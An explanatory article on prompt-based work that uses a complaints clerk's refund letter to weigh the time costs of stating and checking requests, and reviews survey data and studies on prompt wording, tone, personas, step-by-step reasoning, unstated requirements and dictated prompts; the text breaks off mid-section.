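# Prompt-based work and the prompt engineer: which skills workers need when generative AI is the interface

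## What is prompt-based work, and why would it change what workers need to know?

In prompt-based work, a person spends much of the time asking a generative AI system for things and judging what it produces. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or speech in response to a request. The prompt is the request together with any examples and documents that go with it. This work spread after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by 2023 it had its own job title, prompt engineer. Far more people now write prompts as part of another job.

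For example, a clerk at an energy company might have to answer a customer who complains that the company took the same payment twice. Without generative AI, the clerk reads the letter, opens the account, sees that the customer is right, decides to offer a refund and an apology, writes the reply, checks it and sends it. This might take an hour.

With a model, the clerk first decides that the reply should admit the mistake, promise the refund by a certain date and offer nothing more. The clerk then states this in a prompt, specifies the tone and length, and supplies the customer's letter, the payment record and the company's refund policy. A draft appears within seconds. The clerk checks that the amount matches the record and that the policy allows the promise, then accepts the draft, edits a line, or changes the prompt and tries again.

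A clerk who drafts letters with a model does little typing. Clerks always had to decide what a reply should say, but when they wrote it themselves they could decide while writing, and never had to put into words what a good reply would be. Now they have to do that as a separate task. Reading has changed too, because a clerk checking a model's draft has no memory of choosing each figure, as they would with a letter they wrote themselves.

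A large language model (LLM), which its developers train to continue text and follow instructions, writes the draft. It builds the reply a word or part of a word at a time, each one a likely continuation of what came before, so it can produce a fluent sentence with the wrong date in it. It has no access to the customer's account unless someone pastes in the record or connects the two systems. In addition to the clerk's prompt, the model may have a system prompt, which developers who build a complaints tool on top of a model usually provide. This is a set of standing instructions that come before anything the user types (for instance, "never admit legal liability"), and the clerk may never see them. An agent, which is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps with little human input, could look up the account, find the duplicate payment, issue the refund and send the letter.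 The clerk would then have less to write and more to check, because the refund would already have been paid.

### A menu shows what it can do

Most office software works through menus. Suppose the clerk's old complaints system offered twelve standard letters. The clerk can choose only from those twelve, but a newcomer can read the list to find out what the program does. Picking "refund, duplicate payment" brings up the same letter every time. Typed commands, such as programmers use, are harder to use because the user has to remember them or look them up. But the set of commands is still finite, and a command outside it produces an error message.

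An empty prompt box accepts any request but doesn't show which requests will work well. When a request is beyond the model's ability, the model often returns a plausible letter instead of an error message. The same request may also produce a different letter tomorrow. Users now have to remember what the menu used to show them, and they usually learn it by trial and error.

There is some evidence that this learning takes real effort. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 5,000 US adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did, and which of those they did with generative AI. No task had an adoption rate above 70%, so people who do nearly the same work differ a good deal in whether they use these tools for it. Workers with longer experience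 of generative AI used it for more of their tasks. Bick and colleagues think people may make a one-time effort to learn the tool where the benefit is obvious, then apply what they learned to other tasks. Enthusiasm could produce the same pattern, since keen people would start early and use the tool widely. But outside influences on adoption at work also predicted use away from work, which is harder to explain by enthusiasm.

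### When does handing over a task save time?

Suppose a task takes h minutes by hand. Writing the request takes w minutes and checking the result takes v. With probability p the result is usable. If it is not, the worker throws it away and does the task by hand after all. The expected time is

w + v + (1 − p)h

and handing the task over saves time when this is less than h. Rearranged, the condition is

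p > (w + v)/h.

For the clerk, suppose h is 60 minutes, w is 5 and v is 10. Then p has to exceed 15/60, or 25%, so a model that writes a usable letter one time in three is worth using. If the complaint covers two years of payments and the clerk needs 40 minutes to confirm the sums, the threshold rises to 45/60, or 75%, and the same model wastes time. A model may not save time on short tasks either. If the letter takes 12 minutes by hand, and stating the task and checking the result still take 15, using the model is slower even if every letter is usable.

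If models improve until p = 1, the clerk's letter takes 15 minutes, all spent stating the request and checking the result. Better drafting cannot reduce that time unless it also lets the clerk write a shorter request or check the result faster. Stating and checking therefore take up a larger share of the remaining human time as models improve, which is the economic reason to expect these two activities to become central.

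*GDPval*, a study by OpenAI researchers (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), makes a calculation of this kind with measured times. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into test tasks, across 44 occupations. For 220 of these tasks, other experts compared unlabelled work by a model and a human. Doing a task by hand took 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109. The calculation replaces p with the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the expert preferred the model's version. It includes the model's running time, a few minutes, but not the time spent writing the request.

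On those averages, the threshold is 109/404, or about 27%. The speeds below are multiples of the unaided expert's speed, so a value under 1 means the expert was slower with the model.

| Model | Win rate | Model alone, no review | One try, then redo by hand | Retry until a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
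| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 finished its work 90 times faster than the expert did, but the gain shrank to 12% once someone had to read that work and redo the failures. The last column follows from the same inequality. If each try is independent, retrying until the output is usable takes (w + v)/p minutes on average, which is less than h exactly when p exceeds (w + v)/h. Retrying therefore leaves the threshold unchanged, but it increases the expected saving when p is above the threshold and the expected loss when p is below it.

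These numbers probably understate how useful the models are, because beating an expert is much harder than producing something usable. When further experts looked at the GPT-5 products that had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If only those count as unusable, p for GPT-5 is above 80%, and the expert's time under the formula falls by more than half. Patwardhan and colleagues did not do this calculation, but they do point out that real users improve their prompts between tries and get quicker at reviewing. The four models also date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones are stronger. Even so, with a review time of 109 minutes, a model that never failed would make the expert at most 3.7 times faster.

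The same researchers also cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where in the attached files to find a figure and what format the result should have. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts. So w and p are linked, and a worker who saves a minute writing the request may get a failed draft.

The formula also assumes that checking never errs, which is false. If a clerk approves a letter with the wrong refund, the time saved is lost when the customer writes again. The OpenAI calculation likewise leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which in medicine or law could far outweigh all the other terms.

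Workers' own reports are loosely consistent with this. For *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, surveyed 1,106 employed adults about ten common tasks. Workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or mostly redid only 5%. That suggests a high p, but roughly one in six of the AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. Some of those workers may have been doing the task more thoroughly, and light editing is weak evidence of quality because careless readers also edit lightly.

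### How many people work this way?

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page of running survey results, reports that 53% of US employees used AI in their job at least a few times a year as of August 2026. 32% used it a few times a week or more, and 16% used it daily. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and no more than 17% in any other industry. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports similar results from a different survey. It found that 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of eleven job tasks, and that 24% of those, or about 13% of all workers, had used it every day of the past week. Both surveys cover AI in general, so they include some use that involves no prompt.

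The most common uses of AI at work are similar to the clerk's. In the second quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 51% of people who used AI at work used it for writing and editing, 49% for search or research, and 16% for help with coding. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) wrote for Gallup in November that frequent users report spending less time searching and writing. Most of them noticed no change in mental effort.

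Counts of firms using AI are harder to interpret. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reported Census Bureau figures in December that put AI use at 25.0% of US business establishments, with computing and publishing firms above 60%. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69% used AI. The figures differ partly because the executive survey covers four countries and any AI technology, including machine learning for data processing.

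Firm size also matters, because a count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of US firms use AI, or 32% when each firm is weighted by its number of employees. It also reports that some workers use AI for their tasks at firms that have not formally adopted it. Counting workers therefore makes more sense than counting firms when asking what workers need to know.

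Counting hours makes even more sense. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that 39.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work in a given week in the second quarter of 2026. It assisted 6.3% of all work hours, and workers estimated that it saved 2.2% of all work hours. If users work average hours, these shares imply that the typical user spends about a sixth of the working week with these tools, or about six hours out of forty. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed averaged an hour and a half a week.

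Even the heaviest users spend only part of their workday on it. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, put the share of assisted hours in computer and mathematical occupations at 15.1% in the same quarter, up from 9.2% at the end of 2024. The estimate is rough because respondents choose from brackets such as "1 to 4 hours" a day and the series uses the midpoint. It also covers only time spent actively using the tool, so it excludes the hours an agent runs by itself overnight. In a September 2025 survey of workers who had heard of AI in the workplace, 2% said they did "most" of their work with it (Pew Research Center, 2025).

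By the strict definition, prompt-based work is still rare. Prompting has spread mostly as a task that takes up a few hours a week in existing jobs. Clerical and administrative jobs rank high in the usual predictions of which work generative AI could affect, but Bick and colleagues found less adoption there than those predictions suggest. They suggest that these workers may have modest technology skills, or that compliance and privacy rules may stop them from putting a customer's payment record into a prompt.

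## How much does the wording of a prompt change the result?

Suppose the model's draft reply to the overcharged customer contains no refund date. The clerk may never have asked for one, or may have asked in words that the model handled badly. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's language models, treats missing information and poor wording as separate problems.

The review uses "prompt sensitivity" for changes in a model's output when someone rewords or reformats an equivalent request, and "specification fragility" for problems caused by vague or incomplete requests. It treats incomplete requests as the larger issue. A worker who knows that a refund letter needs a date can use that knowledge with whichever model the company buys, but a phrase that improves one model's answers may be useless after the next release.

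### What users added to a better image model

The most careful measurement of what users' prompts contribute comes from research on image generation. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) ran two preregistered experiments to measure prompt adaptation, meaning the changes users make to their prompts as they learn how a particular model behaves. The 3,750 participants wrote nearly 37,000 prompts.

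The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of OpenAI's image generator: DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with automatic rewriting. In the rewriting group, the language model GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before it reached the image model, without showing the participant. OpenAI's service did this by default, so the researchers added a hidden instruction to the plain DALL-E 3 group's prompts, which greatly reduced the rewriting but did not eliminate it.

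In the first experiment, in December 2023, 1,893 people each tried to reproduce one of 15 pictures. They had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts. Each person earned $4, plus $8 if their best image ranked in the top fifth. The generator kept no memory of earlier attempts, so each prompt had to be complete on its own. Jahani and colleagues generated ten images from each prompt and averaged their similarity to the target. They measured similarity with a neural network that converts similar pictures into similar lists of numbers.

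In the second experiment, in mid-2025, 1,857 participants designed a logo without a target, working from a short brief, such as one for a family brewery in Vermont that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. A small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, compared the logos in pairs nearly 21 million times, and the researchers used the wins and losses to score each logo.

In both experiments the people with DALL-E 3 got better images than those with DALL-E 2. They also wrote prompts about 24% longer, with the same share of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words were probably description and not padding. That leaves open whether the better images came from the better model or from the fuller prompts. To find out, the researchers took the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 and ran them on DALL-E 3. This replay splits the gain into two parts:

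total gain = [Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)] + [Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)]

Q is the quality of the result. The first bracket measures the model's contribution, with the prompts held fixed. The second keeps the model fixed and measures how much users added by adapting their prompts.

| | Copying a picture (similarity) | Designing a logo (score) |
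|---|---|---|
| Total gain from DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 | 0.8075 |
| Total gain in standard deviations | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Part due to the model | 0.0084 (51%) | 0.748 (93%) |
| Part due to prompt adaptation | 0.0079 (48%) | 0.0577 (7%) |
| Effect of automatic rewriting on the gain | cut by 58% | raised by 3%, within chance |

Prompt adaptation therefore accounted for about half the gain in copying a picture and about 7% of the gain in designing a logo, where its effect was too small to distinguish from zero. These percentages exaggerate the difference in its effect between the two tasks, because the total gains differ so much. Half of 0.19 standard deviations is about 0.09, and 7% of 0.57 is about 0.04. Adapting prompts helped a little with copying and perhaps a little less with logos, while the new model itself improved the logos far more than the copies.

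Jahani and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. Copying a picture has a fixed target, so any detail the prompt omits can make the copy worse, whereas many different logos would satisfy the brewery. This is plausible, but the experiments also took place 18 months apart and used different measures of quality. As a check, the researchers had people judge about 19,000 pairs of logos, and the judges often disagreed with one another. If quality is that hard to measure, a small benefit from better prompts would be easy to miss. The clerk's letter is closer to copying a picture, since the amount, date and policy are fixed in advance.

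When the researchers ran the prompts that people wrote for DALL-E 3 on DALL-E 2, they worked no better than the prompts written for DALL-E 2. The longer descriptions helped only when the model could use them, so a company may need to revise its prompt library whenever the model changes.

Automatic rewriting did the most harm where precision mattered. GPT-4 received the user's words but not the target picture, and it often added details that took the image further from the target. People whose prompts were rewritten still beat the DALL-E 2 users, but by less than half as much as those whose prompts went through largely unchanged. Extra detail did no measurable harm to a logo. Later software for improving prompts instead tests candidate prompts against examples.

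### A formula for prompting effort

Jahani and colleagues also describe the user's choice with a simple formula. Quality runs from 0 to 1:

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Here θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill and x is the effort the user puts into the prompt. More effort always improves the result, but each extra unit improves it less than the one before. If each unit costs k, the user wants to make Q − kx as large as possible. One more unit of effort adds θs·e^(−θsx) to quality, so the user should stop when that equals k. Solving for x gives the best effort,

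x* = (1/θs) ln(θs/k),

and putting this back into the first formula gives the best quality, 1 − k/(θs). Both hold as long as θs is greater than k.

Suppose k is 0.01 and a new model raises θs from 0.25 to 0.40. Quality then rises from 0.96 to 0.975, and the user's effort falls by roughly 30%, from about 12.9 to 9.2.

Under the replay method, a user who kept effort at 12.9 after the upgrade would reach a quality of 0.994, so the model's contribution is +0.034. Adapting then means reducing effort, which lowers quality to 0.975, a contribution of −0.019. The participants instead wrote longer prompts for the better model, and this improved their results in the copying task. In the formula, effort rises with capacity only while θs is below about 2.7 times k, where even the best achievable quality is under 63%.

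Part of the mismatch may come from the experiment's rules. Participants had to submit ten prompts, and a bonus for beating other people gave them a reason to keep going even when the image was already good. But the formula also leaves out a lot. It treats effort as a single quantity, though a user might describe the lighting, try a synonym or start again. It predicts that more effort helps on any model, yet longer prompts did not produce better images with DALL-E 2. It holds skill fixed, so it leaves out any learning between the first attempt and the tenth. It also omits the work of checking the result, which took most of the clerk's time in the earlier example.

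It is more accurate about who benefits. At θ = 0.25, a user with s = 1 reaches 0.96 and one with s = 0.5 reaches 0.92. At θ = 0.40, they reach 0.975 and 0.95, so the gap shrinks from 0.04 to 0.025. The weakest results also improved most in the copying experiment, with an estimated gain of about 0.022 at the bottom of the range and 0.010 at the top. Most of this narrowing came from the model, and the researchers could not detect any effect of prompt adaptation on the gap.

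### Politeness, threats and personas

Most advice on prompting concerns text, and much of it is about phrasing. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested some of this advice on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. They asked every question 100 times with each version of the prompt. One version began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question".

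Saying "please" changed GPT-4o's accuracy on some questions by as much as 60 percentage points. It helped on some and hurt on others, and the differences cancelled out over the whole set. Meincke and colleagues highlighted the ten largest differences in each direction, and selecting extremes can make chance look like a real effect, but a 60-point gap over 100 tries is much too big to be luck. Still, nobody could have predicted whether the word would help or hurt on a given question. Telling the model how to format its answer was more dependable, and accuracy dropped when the researchers removed that instruction.

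Other tests of tone mostly find small effects, but they differ on whether rudeness helps or hurts. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, found that GPT-4o answered slightly more questions correctly when the prompt was rude. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger test on the same model, with 570 questions and ten runs per tone. Accuracy was 88.70% with polite prompts and 89.04% with rude ones, a difference of about two questions. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found that neutral or very polite prompts did better than very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, though Google's Gemini showed no conclusive difference.

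The results for threats are similar. *Mind Your Tone* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as Dobariya and Kumar's, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with a threatening tone and worst with a neutral one, but the difference was small and other models behaved differently. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that there is no stable relationship between tone and performance, which leaves the clerk free to be as polite to the model as they like.

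A persona is an instruction such as "You are an experienced consumer lawyer". *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested expert personas on six models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, every version of the persona lowered accuracy, and the shortest lowered it least. On open-ended tasks, long personas improved scores in five of eight categories, including writing and extracting information from a text. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared answers to 1,140 questions using 38 expert roles and found little difference overall. The persona answers seemed more expert and better structured, but were harder to read and less direct.

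A persona might therefore improve the tone of the clerk's letter, but it is a poor way to get the refund right. It could even make a mistake harder to notice, since a wrong figure is easier to believe in a confident, professional letter.

### "Think step by step"

Asking a model to reason before it answers, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting, has a better record than asking politely. The model can build on each step it writes out when it produces the next, which helps with problems that need several steps.

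*ReasonLab* (2026) compared ways of prompting a model to reason about multiple-choice questions. The simplest added a short description of a role, and the most elaborate had the model write three worked examples of its own before answering. Five such techniques each raised accuracy by 3.9 to 4.7 percentage points over a direct question, and none clearly beat the others. Repeating the prompt, which makes it longer without asking for reasoning, had no effect on accuracy. The gains came from getting the model to reason, and they disappeared with models that already reason before answering.

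Worked examples have lost even more of their usefulness. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that examples of step-by-step solutions made specialised reasoning models significantly less accurate, while a plain request to think step by step helped them only marginally. The suggested reason is that having to match the examples' style and format distracts the model from the problem.

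*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) found a similar change in programming tasks. Including examples gave double-digit gains with two older models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, but GPT-4o gained little or did worse. GPT-4o still improved somewhat when the prompt contained contrastive explanations, which gave it new information. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) collects earlier results that differ by model. In one, Qwen models kept benefiting from examples even as newer GPT models stopped. In another, the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, found that examples consistently made it worse and advised users to leave them out.

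Someone who learned in 2023 to put worked solutions into every prompt may now be getting worse answers because of it. But examples can also supply information the model otherwise lacks. For instance, the clerk can attach last month's best refund letter to show what the company wants.

### Does rewording still change the answer?

Early studies, reviewed in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), suggested that trivial changes to a prompt could ruin the result. In research first released in 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting, such as spacing, capital letters and the marks between parts of the prompt, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points. In 2024, Cao and colleagues found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. If office software were this sensitive to the prompt, phrasing would be an important skill.

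Some of the reported variation came from bad marking. Many tests look for an exact string of text, or check which answer letter the model rates as most probable, so they can mark a correct answer wrong if its form is unexpected. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions with 12 different prompts, then had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under the usual marking ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation was half a point when the other model judged the answers.

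Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are much less sensitive to phrasing than people had thought. That is convincing for average scores, but their check with human markers is less reassuring for anyone who needs one particular answer. The markers looked at 50 questions from each of six tests, with each question asked using 12 different prompts. For 27% of the questions, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was marked right or wrong. On GPQA Diamond, this happened for 48% of the questions.

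Rewording a prompt can change individual answers without changing the average score, because it corrects some answers and makes others wrong. Sadrieh found this in four models. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from how particular phrasings interacted with particular examples, and a single phrasing was rarely the best or worst for all of them. Meincke and colleagues' results with "please" appear to follow the same pattern.

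If a clerk rewords a prompt after a bad draft and gets a good one, the new wording may have worked only for that customer's letter, though it is easy to conclude that it is better in general. To find out, the clerk would have to try both versions on a test set, a collection of example inputs with known good answers. For a single letter this isn't worth the trouble, and the clerk may as well keep whichever draft is right.

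### What happens when the prompt leaves something out

Incomplete prompts also explain some of the apparent sensitivity to phrasing. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared minimal prompts with full instructions on ten small open models. A minimal prompt might include a film review but no instruction to judge whether it was positive or negative. The full version stated the task and listed the allowed answers. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20–30% across ten minimal prompts, but by only 2–3% across ten full ones.

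Stating the task raised average accuracy by only about 3%, so its main benefit was protection against an unlucky choice of words. On a set of news articles, full instructions did worse than minimal prompts in some tests. Adding two examples of each category gave the most consistent improvement. The models tested are far smaller than the ones most office workers use, and newer reasoning models might not need the examples.

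It is not always clear whether a change to a prompt only rephrases the task or also changes it. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes a test in which models had to pick out important genes from identical data. Two prompts with nearly the same meaning produced different lists, even when each prompt produced almost the same list every time. But the prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may have followed different instructions. A worker who reruns a prompt and gets the same answer knows that the output is stable, but not whether the prompt describes the right task.

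Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt doesn't state. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. They then wrote prompts that included only some of the requirements and checked the outputs against all of them. On average, models met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often when the prompt left it out.

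The models often met requirements that the prompt left out. In 41.1% of cases, they did so more than 98% of the time. This figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for those that apply under certain conditions, such as warning a traveller about the weather. The model would probably add a greeting and sign-off without the clerk asking, but the clerk would need to state a rule that customers with two earlier complaints must get a call from a manager.

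Relying on a model's default behavior is also risky because an update can change it. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Meta's Llama 3. After an update, compliance fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for skimmable text, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it after an update between May and August 2024.

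Stating every requirement in a prompt can lead models to miss some of them. Models met 98.7% of requirements when a prompt contained only one. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. A few of the requirements conflicted, but models also missed some that were compatible with the rest. Newer models may handle longer lists. Shortening a prompt doesn't necessarily improve results, however, and GPT-5 did worse with the trimmed GDPval prompts.

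A good prompt therefore leaves out what the model does reliably and states what it would otherwise miss. Developers do not seem to be good at telling these apart, since models met 65.2% of the requirements that Yang and colleagues took from existing prompts even when the prompt didn't state them. Software can help choose which requirements to include, and some researchers have tried teaching people to write better ones. Developers need good requirements more than the clerk does, because the clerk can read the draft, notice that the refund date is missing and ask for it. A developer's prompt has to work for thousands of letters that the developer will never see.

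## What changes when workers speak to the system instead of typing?

The clerk could also say the prompt aloud, which is faster than typing it. 虎嗅网's *语音输入崛起* (2026), an article on the rise of dictation from a Chinese business news site, gives typical speeds of 130 to 150 words a minute for speech and 40 to 60 for typing. At those speeds, a 120-word prompt takes two to three minutes to type and less than a minute to say.

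That saves about a minute and a half, which is little compared with the ten minutes it takes to check the letter. In the earlier example, speaking the prompt lowers the minimum success rate at which the model is worth using from 25% to about 22%. If the clerk spends more than 90 seconds correcting transcription errors, typing would have been quicker.

### From speech to prompt

When a worker dictates a prompt, software transcribes the speech into the prompt box, where the worker can correct the text before sending it. In a live conversation, the system answers aloud within a second or two, so the worker usually can't correct anything first.

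Dictation can lose information at each step. When a clerk dictates a prompt, the microphone also picks up the colleague on the phone at the next desk. Speech recognition software then transcribes the sound. 虎嗅网 puts the error rate of one OpenAI transcription model at 2.5%, or three words in a 120-word prompt. Most such errors are harmless, but "fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike, and confusing them could change the amount of a refund. The transcript also leaves out the clerk's tone of voice.

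Many dictation tools then pass the transcript to a language model, which removes each "um" and false start and may rewrite the rest. Granola, known for its meeting-notes software, began offering this free in any application in October 2026 (Agarwal, 2026, *Granola’s new voice typing feature lets you ditch the keyboard*). One advertised use is writing detailed AI prompts, in which case the model that responds to the prompt receives only the cleaned-up version.

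### Typed and spoken prompts in a programming class

The largest comparison of typed and spoken prompts comes from an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. *Say What?* (Riegel, Pădurean and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 919 students who had to get GPT-4o-mini to write short programs. The students saw examples of what each program should do, such as counting the negative numbers in a list, and described it in ordinary language. They could type or speak, and their speech appeared as text that they could edit before sending.

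The table shows how often the first prompt produced a working program, with the number of students in brackets.

| Task | Typed | Spoken, unedited | Spoken, then edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the negative numbers | 52% (830) | 35% (51) | 38% (26) |
| Add up the even numbers | 58% (831) | 38% (40) | 50% (30) |
| Find the last zero | 36% (830) | 31% (35) | 26% (35) |

On the first two tasks, unedited spoken prompts had about half the odds of success of typed ones. On the third, the differences could have been due to chance. Edited transcripts did not differ significantly from typed prompts on any task, so Riegel and colleagues suggest that editing may remove the disadvantage. The groups are too small to be confident of that. On the first task, the success rate was only three percentage points higher with editing, and on the third, edited prompts had the lowest success rate.

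The students also chose how to enter their prompts, and 88.5% only typed. Those who tried speaking may have differed from the rest in ways that affected their results. The researchers had not set up the transcription software to expect programming terms, which probably made it less accurate.

These students lost little when a first attempt failed. Nearly all of them solved every task they tried, and those who sent unedited transcripts needed about as many messages as those who typed. A misheard instruction would matter more if the clerk gave it to an agent that could issue refunds.

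### Thinking before speaking

Many students preferred typing because it helped them think. One wrote, "I am not bottlenecked by my typing speed, but rather, my thought speed." The researchers coded 250 comments by hand and found 44 positive mentions of typing as an aid to planning. For speech, they found 6 positive mentions and 17 negative ones.

Someone who types can start with the refund date, go back to add the apology, and delete a sentence that no longer fits, while a speaker has to work out the order beforehand or fix the transcript afterwards. But some students found it easier to express a first idea by talking, and a few liked to speak a rough version and then edit it by typing.

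*StepWrite* (El Alaoui, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment that measured how people spent their time when writing by voice. Twenty-five people drafted two emails by voice, an invitation to friends and a reply to a professor. Each person used Microsoft Word's dictation, ChatGPT's live voice mode and StepWrite, a program the researchers had built, and then corrected the drafts with a keyboard.

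When people dictated an email in Word, they drafted it in about a minute but spent more than 100 seconds fixing it. The raw text averaged 63 words per sentence, largely because it lacked punctuation. With ChatGPT, they spent longer talking and less than a minute revising. Total times were similar. The invitation took 154 seconds with Word and 150 with ChatGPT, and the reply took 185 seconds with Word and 168 with ChatGPT. But ChatGPT's drafts needed about two edits each, compared with eight or nine for Word's.

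StepWrite asked the user one question at a time, such as who the email was for, and wrote the draft from the answers. This took longest, at 248 seconds for the invitation and 200 for the reply, but the drafts needed only about one edit and the finished emails were longer. People rated it less mentally demanding than the other two. Answering the questions took care of some of the planning that a speaker otherwise has to do alone. A clerk could get similar help by asking a chatbot to interview them before it drafts a letter.

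### Cleaning up the transcript can make the prompt worse

In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing hesitations from spoken prompts makes answers more accurate. They gave five open models questions in arithmetic, programming, science and general knowledge. They used a language model to rewrite each written question as someone might say it, then applied different kinds of clean-up. They also made versions with typing errors. The changes below are relative to each model's accuracy on the original questions.

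| Version of the question | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| As in casual conversation | −7.4% |
| Casual, with filler words removed | −7.6% |
| Casual, with the wording tightened | −7.0% to −8.1% |
| Casual, compressed into concise text | −24.1% |
| As in a prepared talk | −4.1% |
| Written, with filler words added | −4.4% |
| Written, with typing errors (average of six kinds) | −3.0% |

Adding filler words to a written question did some harm, but removing them from a spoken one did not help. People who speak casually also structure their sentences differently, put facts in a different order and use loose terms instead of exact ones, and these differences remain after the fillers are removed. The losses were largest where the new version kept the fewest of the original words and word fragments. The compressed versions kept only 52% of them.

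Some of the damage from compression came from lost information. When Hu and colleagues counted only the questions that another model judged to have kept their meaning, the drop shrank from 24.1% to 14.9%. A tool that shortens the clerk's rambling instructions may likewise delete the rule that customers with two earlier complaints must get a phone call.

Speech did worse than typing on arithmetic and programming, where the model had to construct an answer, but equally well on multiple-choice questions. Switching on step-by-step reasoning in one model almost eliminated the harm from typing errors, but only reduced the loss from casual speech from 6.4 percentage points to 5.5. That test used 164 arithmetic questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

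These results probably exaggerate the problem for office workers. The models were much smaller than the ones behind commercial assistants, and Hu and colleagues warn against applying their figures to the larger models. The questions were also rewritten to resemble speech, not spoken by real people. They were complete to begin with, so the rewriting could only make them worse, whereas a real speaker may mention something they would not have bothered to type. The Auckland students' unedited spoken prompts were longer than the typed ones on all three tasks.

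Still, the advice that makers of dictation tools should remove only the hesitations is sensible. Polishing suits an email to a colleague, who would find a raw transcript tiring to read. For a prompt, a worker can switch the rewriting off, or at least check that the rewritten version keeps every condition.

### Talking to a model live

A live system has to reply quickly, which leaves it little time to reason. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a May 2026 article, reports that OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 took 1.12 seconds to produce audio at its lowest reasoning setting and scored 71.8% on a set of spoken reasoning questions. At a high setting, it scored 96.6% but took 2.33 seconds. Conversation feels natural only with delays under about half a second, which neither setting achieved.

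*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) compared text and voice AI agents on 278 customer service tasks, such as exchanging a purchase or changing a flight, with software playing the customer. GPT-5 completed 85% of them by text. Three live voice systems completed 31% to 51% when the customer spoke clearly with an American accent, and 26% to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions.

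That gap is closing quickly. *τ-voice*, an update from Sierra, the company behind the test, reports that the top score among live systems rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. Some newer systems also avoid the choice between speed and reasoning. GPT-Live-1, which OpenAI released to developers in September 2026, can listen and talk at the same time while it passes harder problems to other models, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*.

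Models that process sound directly can also follow an instruction less well when it is spoken than when it is written. *Do What I Say* (Züfle, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with recordings of 19 people reading out prompts for nine tasks, including translation and summarising, across 11 languages. The researchers gave two small open models each prompt as text and as speech.

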